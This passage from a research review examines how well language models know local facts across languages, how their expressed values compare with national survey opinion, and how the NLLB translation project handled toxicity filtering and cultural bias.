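| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
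| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 50.0 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

The first four are commercial models. Gemma 4 was the best of the open models, 12.4 points behind Gemini.

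Every model in the table except Qwen 3 did better on widely documented local facts than on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics and physics. Scores were lower on local facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the open ones. Gemma 4's score dropped by 23 points.

The scores for laws and rules are probably higher than the models would get in ordinary use. The prompt named the country each question came from, so the test does not measure how often models answer as if the user lived in the United States.

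The ranking of the leading models is also provisional. GPT-5.5 ran with low reasoning effort, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. Even in this test, Gemini did not come first in 36 of the 91 languages, although it trailed by a statistically significant margin in only eight of those. A developer working in one language should compare models in that language.

### Why local facts are harder to reach in English

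As mentioned earlier, the commercial models did better in the original language than in English, and most of the open models did worse. Splitting the commercial models' results by kind of question shows where they lost points in English:

| Model | Same everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented | Mainly local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
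| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 6.8 |

Translation into English lowered these models' scores about as much on documented local facts as on universal ones, but by 5 to 8 points more on locally held facts. The open models show a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B scored 10 points higher in English on universal questions but only 0.3 points higher on locally held facts.

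One explanation is that a model recalls a fact more easily in the language it learned it in. Another is that GPT-5.5's translations lost some of the meaning. The name of a dish or a dance may have no English equivalent. About one in eight questions in INCLUDE-2.0 is about language and linguistics, and a question about correct spelling in Hausa, for example, might make no sense in English. Nobody can say how much each explanation contributes without a full human check of the translations. In either case, someone who wants local information from a leading model is better off asking in the local language.

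### Separating weak language from missing knowledge

Every question comes in two languages, so a model can answer it correctly in both, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. If a model is right only in English, this suggests that it has the fact but cannot use it in the other language. It may have a poor command of that language, or it may have trouble recalling local facts in particular when using it.

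Romanou and colleagues use the universal questions to tell these apart. They first take the questions about particular places that a model answered correctly in English, and calculate the share it got wrong in the original language. They then do the same for universal questions, where missing local knowledge cannot be the cause, and subtract:

extra loss = share lost on place-specific questions − share lost on universal questions

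| Model | Place-specific | Universal | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 10.5% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32.7% | 26.9% | 5.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 39.9% | 40.3% | −0.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 47.1% | 46.4% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 54.2% | 3.3 |

Qwen 3 32B had the largest extra loss of any model, but even its loss was about four fifths matched on universal questions, and that share looks like ordinary difficulty with the language. Lucky guesses inflate the first two columns, especially for weak models, because a model that guesses correctly in English will usually get the same question wrong when it guesses again.

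This fits da Silva and Eicher's finding that models lose accuracy in other languages even when the passage they are given contains the answer. But the calculation covers only facts that a model could give in English, so it leaves out facts the model lacks altogether.

### Knowledge-dark questions

For those, Romanou and colleagues looked for questions that models failed in both languages. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance on it in English and in the original. Of the questions about fixed local facts, whether widely documented or not, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was much higher in some countries:

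| Country | Questions about fixed local facts | Knowledge-dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceeded 30%, but with only 94 to 259 questions each.

Models may fail some of these questions in both the original language and English because of translation errors rather than gaps in knowledge. The Ghanaian questions are in six languages, including Dangme, Ewe and Ga, and the best model answered fewer than half the questions correctly in each of those three. GPT-5.5 had to translate from these languages. If it misread a Dangme question, the English version would be wrong too, and models would fail both. Such errors would be mistaken for missing knowledge most often in the countries whose languages models read worst.

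The NaijaFacts results are further evidence that the gap is real for Nigeria. Models scored much lower on Nigerian statistics than on British and American ones. The questions were in English, so the low scores did not depend on translation from a Nigerian language.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of the rest. In Ghana and Nigeria, about half of the knowledge-dark questions had scores significantly below chance, and in Qatar nearly all did. Guessing would give scores near 25%. Lower scores mean that many models preferred the same wrong option, either because they share a misconception or because the option marked as correct is wrong. The Galician results suggest that some answer keys are wrong. The best model scored only 31.7% on the 350 Galician questions, although Galician is so close to Portuguese that a leading model should read it easily. Native speakers checked that the questions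 matched the original documents, but that check could have missed wrong answers.

The exams also differ in subject and difficulty from country to country. Romanou and colleagues warn against using INCLUDE-2.0 to compare what models know about different countries, and that warning should apply to these percentages too. The percentages are best used to identify places that need closer study.

### Whether larger models close the language gap

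Larger open models were more accurate overall, but it is unclear whether their accuracy was also more even across languages. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in English than in the original language on universal questions.

| Family | Smaller model | English lead | Larger model | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 | 27B | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 9.6 | 32B | 7.3 |
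| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 | 70B | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 | 32B | 13.0 |
| Apertus | 8B | 9.2 | 70B | 9.2 |

The lead shrank in four of the five families. Romanou and colleagues tested the trend with a regression that also allows for differences between model families, languages and questions. Its core is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log N + β₂c + β₃c log N

where N is the number of parameters relative to the average, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The estimate for β₂ was −0.371, which means that at average size the odds of a correct answer were about 31% lower in the original language. A positive β₃ would mean that the gap narrows with size. The estimate was 0.079, with a plausible range from −0.214 to 0.447, so the gap could be narrowing, widening or staying the same. With only six model families to compare, a real improvement could easily go undetected.

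### Why Apertus and Aya scored low

Apertus and Aya Expanse were built for many languages, yet both scored well below general-purpose models. Age and size explain part of the gap. Aya Expanse dates from 2024 and Gemma 4 from 2026. The Tiny Aya models, which scored 35% to 37%, have only 3.35 billion parameters.

The large Apertus scored 16 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B, although it is newer and the same size. It was also 15 points behind in English, so its problem is not mainly with small languages. Among models of about 8 billion parameters, multilingual design seems to help a little. Aya Expanse scored 39.4% and Apertus 38.0%, compared with 34.7% for Llama 3.1 and 35.7% for Mistral. Qwen 3 8B, which is newer than Aya Expanse, scored 54.5%.

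The answer format may also have lowered some models' scores. Each model had to write the letter of its chosen option, and a reply without a recognisable letter scored zero. This may explain why the large Apertus scored only half a point higher than the small one.

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, avoided this problem by checking which of four options a model assigned the highest probability. They gave 30 open models 3,300 quiz questions in six large European languages. Aya Expanse 32B and Apertus 70B scored highest, with 61% and 60% in Dutch, compared with 58% for Llama 3.1 70B and 45% for Qwen 3.5 27B. On INCLUDE-2.0, Qwen 3.5 had beaten both by at least 10 points. The quiz did not use the chat format that models like Qwen are trained on, which may have lowered their scores, and it covered no small languages. Still, INCLUDE-2.0 probably understates the knowledge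 in Apertus and Aya.

### Everyday knowledge without answer options

Exams leave out much of what people know about the place they live in, and multiple choice lets a model recognise an answer it could not have produced. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested both kinds of answer with an extended version of BLEnD. At least five local people per place answered questions such as what schoolchildren most often eat as a snack. A model then had to give a short answer that matched one of theirs. These are GPT-4.1's scores for seven places:

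| Place and language | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

INCLUDE-2.0 found that asking in the local language helped strong models and hurt most weak ones. Here the same split appears within one model, GPT-4.1. It answered questions about everyday life in France better when asked in French, but its Irish seems to have been too weak for asking in Irish to help with questions about Ireland.

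Strict marking may exaggerate the difference. Answers were scored by matching words, after some adjustment for endings and accents. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Irish and Basque words also change form a lot, so word matching could have missed correct answers in those languages.

Multiple choice made the task far easier. On questions about Ireland in English, GPT-4.1 scored 60% with short answers and 91% with four options. For Morocco, the scores were 43% and 85%. The wrong options were typical answers from other countries, which may be easier to rule out than the wrong options in an exam. Even so, INCLUDE-2.0 probably overstates how often a model would give a user the right local fact without being shown options.

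GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 59.5%. The best competing system averaged the same, although it combined the newer GPT-5.2 with a searchable collection of regional facts. Some answers counted as errors may be correct ones that none of the local people gave.

*Global PIQA* compares everyday questions translated from English with questions that speakers wrote in their own language. In Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, the best score was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, from Madagascar, the scores were 95% and 76%. The real drop is larger, because the translated questions had four options and the local ones only two. Counting only the accuracy above guessing,

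(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

In Lingala, the best score falls from 89% on the translated questions to 44% on the local ones, and in Malagasy it falls from 93% to 52%. The best models can evidently read both languages well but know much less about daily life where people speak them. Each score is based on only about 100 questions, and the local questions vary in difficulty. In Isoko, a Nigerian language, the best score was 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the local ones.

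## Which values models express in different languages

Questions about values, such as how important religion is, have no correct answers, so researchers give a model questions from an opinion survey and measure how far its answers are from those of people in a particular country. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used this method to compare models with groups of Americans. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five models with many countries and found that their answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Most later studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981.

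### From survey answers to a distance

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes a typical question, "How important is religion in your life?", with answers from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). A researcher can ask a model the question many times and count its answers, or ask it to give a percentage for each option. The invented figures below compare one model with two countries.

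| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very important | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 2. Rather important | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 3. Not very important | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 4. Not at all important | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The model's average answer is the same as both countries' averages, but its individual answers are much more like those of country B. Country A is deeply divided, and the model never gives either of the two answers that most people there chose.

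A common measure that captures this is the Wasserstein distance. It is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other, usually divided by the largest possible move:

distance = average steps moved / (number of options − 1)

To match country A, 40% of the model's answers would have to move from 2 to 1 and another 40% from 3 to 4. The average move is 0.8 steps, so the distance is 0.8 / 3 = 0.27. For country B it is 0.1 / 3 = 0.03. Some researchers also divide the model's standard deviation by the country's. The model's answers are 37% as spread out as country A's and 75% as spread out as country B's.

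### Who in Europe agrees with the models

In August 2026, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individual people as well as with countries. They used the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models 53 questions, 20 times each, in English and without naming a country. They took each model's most common answer and left out eight questions that some models would not answer. For each person and question, they calculated

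agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's high score may partly reflect its tendency to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

The researchers then compared groups of people, averaging over the ten models:

| Groups compared (higher agreement first) | Difference in agreement |
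|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

These differences are small, at most a little under half a step on a five-point scale. People with more money, more education or a stronger interest in politics agreed more with the models, and religious people agreed less. People with doctorates agreed noticeably more than those with master's degrees.

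The youngest and oldest people agreed with the models less on average, but the pattern differed from model to model. People on farms or in the countryside agreed with the models more than city residents did.

Several questions concern gay rights and gender equality, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower agreement among people with traditional views.

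The differences between countries in agreement with the models hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the data to give every country roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits. The reweighting tested whether Sweden, for example, scores higher than Bulgaria only because it has more of the kinds of people who agree with the models. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model. This was about as much as 15 personal traits explained together, or more.

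That result depends on what counts as a value. In 21 of the survey's questions, respondents read a description of a person's general priorities and say how much that person is like them. On these questions, country mattered much less for most of the models, so a finding that a model is "closer to Sweden" may largely reflect opinions on current political issues.

### Whether asking in a country's language moves the answers

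Changing the language changes a model's answers, but often not in the direction of the people who speak it. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and 13 countries. They measured

improvement = distance of the original English answer − distance of the new answer

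where both distances are from the answers of people interviewed in that language. When the prompt named a country, they used only people from that country. A positive number means that the model moved closer to them.

| Model | Language only | User's country named | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
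| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching language moved the models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on the same scale, but for three of the four models the new answers were slightly further from the speakers' own. Asking for a prediction brought the answers closest for every model except Claude, for which role play did equally well. With GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The models evidently encode some information about national opinion that their answers do not reflect when the models are asked for their own views.

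Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a much stronger effect of language in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They tested eight models on ten countries, and prompting in a country's language brought the answers closer to that country's opinion in over 82% of 240 comparisons. With Chinese prompts, average similarity to Chinese opinion rose from 0.812 to 0.837, about the same gain as from telling the models in English to answer as a person from China.

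The difference probably comes partly from the method. Liu and colleagues showed the models five examples and had them give a percentage for each option, which is closer to predicting a survey than to giving an opinion. Their average also includes older models such as GPT-3.5. With GPT-5, the newest model, Chinese prompts raised similarity to China from 0.835 to 0.860, but naming China in an English prompt raised it to 0.895. German prompts did not help GPT-5.

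Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), also found that naming a culture in the prompt affected the models' answers more than changing the language. They put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. Giving a cultural perspective in the local language worked no better than giving it in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

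Language is a weak signal partly because many countries share one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire about acceptable behaviour. Although the prompts named the country, none of four recent models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

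The political opinions models express also vary little between Western languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, had models agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They found no significant difference in overall left–right position between English and the other languages, but they did find a few differences on single issues. For example, the models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. All five languages have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less.

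### Whether a model's country of origin matters

Chinese and American models give similar answers to broad moral questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from each country with thousands of Chinese and American people on two questionnaires. One covered moral principles such as loyalty and fairness. The other, from the World Values Survey, asked whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers than American models did, but the difference was only a tenth the size of the overall lean. Prompting models in Chinese or assigning them a Chinese identity also reduced the lean only slightly.

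In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Even the Chinese models' answers matched the United States better than China.

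The models also gave similar answers for all 20 countries, close to the middle of most dimensions. India therefore had the smallest distance from the models, but only because its real scores are close to the global average. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, China 0.87 and Bangladesh 0.59. By this formula, a model that always gave the global average would score 1 for every country. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models seem to have done worse than if they had always given the global average. This reading is tentative because the paper's text describes the numerator of the ratio differently. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

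A model's origin matters more when the subject is political. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings varied with both language and origin. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to many Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders.

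These findings are compatible because a model's general moral outlook can come from training text that many developers share, while its treatment of Hong Kong politicians can depend on local sources or on what its developer permits. China requires its models to express socialist values, as Haslett and colleagues note, but a question about divorce might not reveal that requirement's effect.

### Whether post-training narrows the range of views

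The best evidence comes from models that researchers can test at each stage of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3 post-training. The models received short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six World Values Survey questions. In the table, a spread of 1 means the predictions varied as much as people's real answers.

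| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-trained model, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The first stage of post-training removed half the spread in the model's answers and barely improved accuracy. Later stages restored almost none of that spread. Before post-training, the model's answers varied too much, and some of that variation was probably noise, since its predictions were further off on average. But its overall distribution of answers was the closest to people's of any model in the study.

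Training on survey answers made the predictions more accurate but narrowed their spread further. For Nigeria, the final model's predictions had only 11% of the real spread. Making its output more random hardly helped.

Scoring only correct predictions favors answers with little variation. Ziaei calculated that always giving a country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models were, even though those answers would have no spread.

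*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found the same problem in six small models trained on survey answers from 14 countries. Training made every model's answers more similar to people's. But the models' scores on a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, while real people scored 37.9. When asked how often they attend religious services, the trained models mostly gave the most common human answer, which only 39% of people had chosen. A developer who uses this method to make a model answer more like Nigerians may therefore produce one that treats all Nigerians alike.

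*Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that training on example answers largely sets the values a model expresses, and that standard preference training changes them little. The training language matters less. Weeber and colleagues trained two small models to agree with left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos, and the models' opinions moved in the same direction in all five languages tested. A developer who adjusts a model's politics in English should therefore expect to change them in German and Italian too.

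The narrowing may be weaker in longer text. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured the variety in models' arguments about values and found that, in most cases, post-training reduced it little or not at all. A model may consistently give one answer to a survey question and still be able to explain several points of view.

### How far to trust survey answers

A model's answer can change with the wording of a question or the order of its options. Weeber and colleagues first tested 15 models for consistency and excluded 9 that failed at least half of the tests on average. Newer or larger models are often more consistent, and comparisons between countries can hold even when individual answers change. When Liu and colleagues changed the order of options and the examples in the prompt, each model's pattern of similarity to different countries stayed almost the same (correlations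 of at least 0.96). Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, asked one model to answer as Saudi and American people, using eight forms of the request. The difference between the two nationalities had the same direction in all eight.

People also rarely ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10. Asking models to describe political figures avoids this problem because it resembles an ordinary request for information. Forced choices also hide refusals. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 declined about a fifth of the prompts, often on the more controversial subjects. Weeber and colleagues also had their models write political summaries, and these leaned the same way as the models' survey answers. Survey results therefore carry over to some open-ended writing, but nobody has shown that a model whose questionnaire answers are close to a country's gives better advice to people there.

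The human answers are also hard to compare, because a question about authority or trust may mean different things in different societies, and researchers can mistake that for a difference in values. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods that warned against comparing value scores from the World Values Survey outside advanced democracies. Earlier checks found the European Social Survey more comparable across countries, which was one reason to use it, but it has no data on countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, raise the more basic question of whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. They use the term to describe patterns in a model's output, which is enough for the comparisons here.

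Even a close match may not show that a model has learned what people in a country think. The model could be repeating what others write about them, and *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that the two can look identical in the results. The study of everyday norms found a clear case of this for the United States. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, but those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

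### Whether a model should match national opinion

Researchers disagree about what a good result would be. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the average of world opinion, since no model can match every country at once. But the worked example shows what an average can hide, and a world average would depend on whether each country or each person counts equally. *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no position on whether answers should vary with language. Variation could bring a model's answers closer to its users' values, but it would also make the model less consistent.

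Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model is possible. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that democracy needs competing viewpoints, and they warn against rules meant to make models "unbiased". Their argument supports having several models with different outlooks, but that is less helpful to someone whose language only one or two models handle well.

A model that matches the majority opinion in a country can also harm minorities there. If most people oppose adoption by gay couples, the model would express that view to a gay user who asks for advice about adopting. The European results show how much opinion varies with religion, income and education within a country, and a model that infers nationality from a user's language would not account for these differences.

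The right aim depends on the task. A researcher who uses a model to predict survey results needs the whole distribution of opinion, including minority views. A person asking how to refuse an invitation from a colleague in Cairo needs accurate information about local norms, but does not need the model to express the same values. For that person, poor estimates of how societies differ are a more serious fault than answers that resemble a Swede's. The four models in the norms study understated those differences by more than half and often failed to identify which societies were stricter.

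## What the two projects do about cultural bias

No Language Left Behind and TrustLLM both had cultural aims, although most of what they built and tested concerns language. NLLB's team hoped translation would help keep small languages alive and carry their speakers' knowledge to the rest of the world. TrustLLM's partners wanted AI that reflects European values.

### What speakers told the NLLB team

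The NLLB team began by interviewing 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages, a third of them African. The video interviews lasted an hour and a half on average. According to *No Language Left Behind*, most of the speakers had emigrated to the United States or Europe, and 17 of them worked in technology.

More than half feared that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to use them. Some blamed culture, because books, films and social media in widely spoken languages draw audiences away from local work, which then struggles to survive. Others blamed economics, because English leads to better jobs, so poorer countries put their resources into teaching it.

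Many speakers saw translation as a partial remedy. An Igbo speaker hoped it would lead more people to write about Igbo culture in Igbo. Another speaker said that if outsiders could read such articles in translation, their writers would have a reason to write more. But a Bhojpuri speaker complained that correcting a commercial system's output took longer than translating by hand, and a speaker of Moroccan Arabic warned against favouring one form of Arabic over the others.

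The researchers defend their sample by arguing that emigrants keep close ties with home and that people in technology know its risks. Both points are reasonable, but many of the interviewees were fluent in English, unlike the people who most need translation. A Tigrinya speaker noted that under 20% of Ethiopians had internet access. The interviews are good evidence of what some speakers hope for and fear, but not of how common those views are.

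The team partly tested the worry about Arabic by comparing six regional varieties, not including Moroccan, with Modern Standard Arabic. In the human translations into Tunisian Arabic, an average of 32% of the words in a sentence did not appear in the standard version. In NLLB-200's translations from English, the figure was 39%, so the model was not simply producing standard Arabic labelled as Tunisian. But some of the difference from standard Arabic is probably error, since the model's Tunisian scored only 38.2 on chrF++, compared with 50.5 for Najdi, a variety very close to the standard.

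### How the toxicity filter works

NLLB's main safety test was for added toxicity, meaning offensive words in a translation that have no basis in the source. The model translated the Northern Kurdish word for "claw" as "penis" in a sentence about a dinosaur. It also gave "It's a pain in the ass" as the translation of a Quechua remark about treating symptoms.

To find such errors, the team made lists of offensive terms in 200 languages. Translators started from an English list of profanities, slurs, sexual terms and bullying expressions, and could add around 40 local terms. Half of the lists have 143 entries or fewer, but they range from 36 to 6,078, partly because some languages have many forms of each word.

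The team also used the lists to clean its training data. Let t(x) be the number of listed terms in sentence x. The filter removes a pair of sentences x and y if

|t(x) − t(y)| ≥ 2

A large difference usually means the two sentences are not translations of each other, and a model trained on them may learn to add insults.

The lists work much better in English than in most other languages. The researchers tested them on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, using NLLB-200 to translate the comments from English. The English list detected 71% of the toxic comments. The average for other languages was 23%, even though it included only languages that NLLB-200 translates fairly well. Some insults may have been missed because the translation removed them.

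Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the filter on ten translation directions. They report that it removed about 30% of the sentence pairs, raised chrF++ by 5% and reduced added toxicity by about the same amount. The detailed results are less even:

| Direction | chrF++ before | chrF++ after | Toxic items before | Toxic items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Samoan | 48.7 | 49.4 | 33 | 22 |
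| English to Southern Sotho | 44.4 | 44.4 | 9 | 6 |
| English to Twi | 35.7 | 36.7 | 138 | 136 |
| English to Umbundu | 13.1 | 23.3 | 1 | 0 |
| English to Venetian | 37.7 | 40.6 | 14 | 22 |
| The same five into English | 44.0 (average) | 45.1 (average) | 13 (total) | 11 (total) |

(The 2024 paper names Somali instead of Samoan, but the language code in the original results is Samoan's.)

Half of the gain in quality comes from translation into Umbundu, a language spoken in Angola. Without it, the gain is 2.5%. The number of toxic items fell from 208 to 197, but the drop in Samoan alone was at least that large, and the number rose in Venetian. Two thirds of the items were in Twi, where the filter made almost no difference, possibly because the Twi list contains a word with an innocent everyday meaning.

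It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the toxicity rule. Filtering removed about half of the training pairs in the five directions out of English, and it seems unlikely that so many differed by two or more offensive terms. *No Language Left Behind* describes testing a pipeline that includes toxicity filtering, so the other filters may have removed most of the pairs.

A word list cannot catch a translation that is culturally wrong but contains no offensive terms. It would miss the mined pair about God and the Buddha, a translation that addressed a grandmother as if she were a child, or one that described a Muslim funeral in Christian terms.

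The researchers acknowledge that their lists miss offence that does not depend on particular words. They also expect some cultural bias in the lists, because nearly all the first drafts were translated from English, mostly American English. Some English insults have no equivalent in other languages, and vice versa. Few translators were available for small languages, so each of those lists may reflect a single outlook.

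### A translation keeps the assumptions of its source

Even a perfect translator would leave most cultural bias in place. NLLB-200 does not account for the reader, the country or the purpose of the text. For example, if an English leaflet explains new mothers' rights under US federal law, an accurate Yorùbá translation would give mothers in Nigeria information about laws that do not apply there.

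A professional translator would probably notice the problem. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) explain that translators ask for a brief describing the text's purpose and the readers' culture, education and language variety, and also use their own knowledge of both societies. They cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation are not professional translators, and many of these users do not know that such information matters.

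Schools of thought disagree on whether a translator should adapt the leaflet. Carpuat and colleagues describe one that requires the exact meaning and form of the original, and another that lets the translator change the text to suit the client's purpose. A third sees translation as a tool against inequality and would sometimes have the translator refuse the job. NLLB's team chose faithfulness to the source. That seems right for software that cannot ask questions, since users wouldn't want a program to silently change the law cited in a contract. But it also means that translations score better on the team's tests when they keep the source's assumptions. On XSTS, the human rating scale, a translation of the leaflet that replaced American law with Nigerian law would lose marks for changing the meaning.

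Translation widens access to knowledge but doesn't add local knowledge. This hardly matters for a chemistry textbook, because its content is equally true everywhere, and a student who reads only Yorùbá gains a great deal from a translation. But translation helps with questions about Nigerian law, food or customs only if someone has already written a good answer in another language.

Translated text also changes what later models learn. Suppose a small language has 10,000 articles online, 40% of them about the region where people speak it. If translators add 90,000 articles from English, 1% of them about the region, the regional share falls to 4.9%.

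| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Articles about the region | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Share about the region | 40% | 4.9% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a language can gain local articles while local subjects become a much smaller part of its text. A model trained on the larger collection would probably write the language better and answer questions about the region slightly more accurately. But most of its text in that language would describe other places, so it might respond as if its users lived there. Developers could give the original articles more weight, but they would first have to tell them apart from the translations, which is difficult in small languages.

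### Does translation carry local culture outward?

NLLB's team also argues that if translation let outsiders read what people write in Igbo or Wolof, those writers would gain an audience and knowledge would no longer flow only from the West. In 2022, *No Language Left Behind* said that the project "could motivate" more people to write in such languages. In 2024, Costa-jussà and colleagues stated as fact that access to machine translation "motivates" them. Neither paper measures whether people wrote more in these languages.

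NLLB-200 does suit this purpose, because it is generally better at translating into English than out of it. An English speaker should therefore get a better translation of a Wolof article than a Wolof speaker gets of an English one.

The published figures on NLLB's use on Wikipedia do not show whether articles were mostly translated into or out of low-resource languages. The NLLB team said it offered the tool to help editors create articles in languages that other systems did not support, which mostly brings outside content in. Translating outward also requires original writing in these languages, and the web has far less of it than in English.

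A better test would count articles written first in Igbo and later translated, before and after NLLB's release, and compare the change with the change in similar languages that NLLB does not cover. Until someone does this, the claim is unproven, and the opposite effect is also plausible. Some interviewees feared that foreign films and websites were crowding out local ones, and good translation makes foreign material easier to enjoy. But translation also lets people use that material without switching to English, which could relieve the economic pressure on their languages.

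The team also warns that communities that become more visible online are easier to watch and censor, and that translation can expose them to scams and false information. Another risk is that people with internet access and technical skills will benefit before their neighbours.

### Stereotypes in TrustLLM's work

TrustLLM's official work on bias concerns minorities. CORDIS lists a dataset for measuring a model's "potential biases toward minority groups", and the project's progress report there, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, mentions bias datasets for Danish and Dutch. Neither gives the datasets' size or design, or any model's score.

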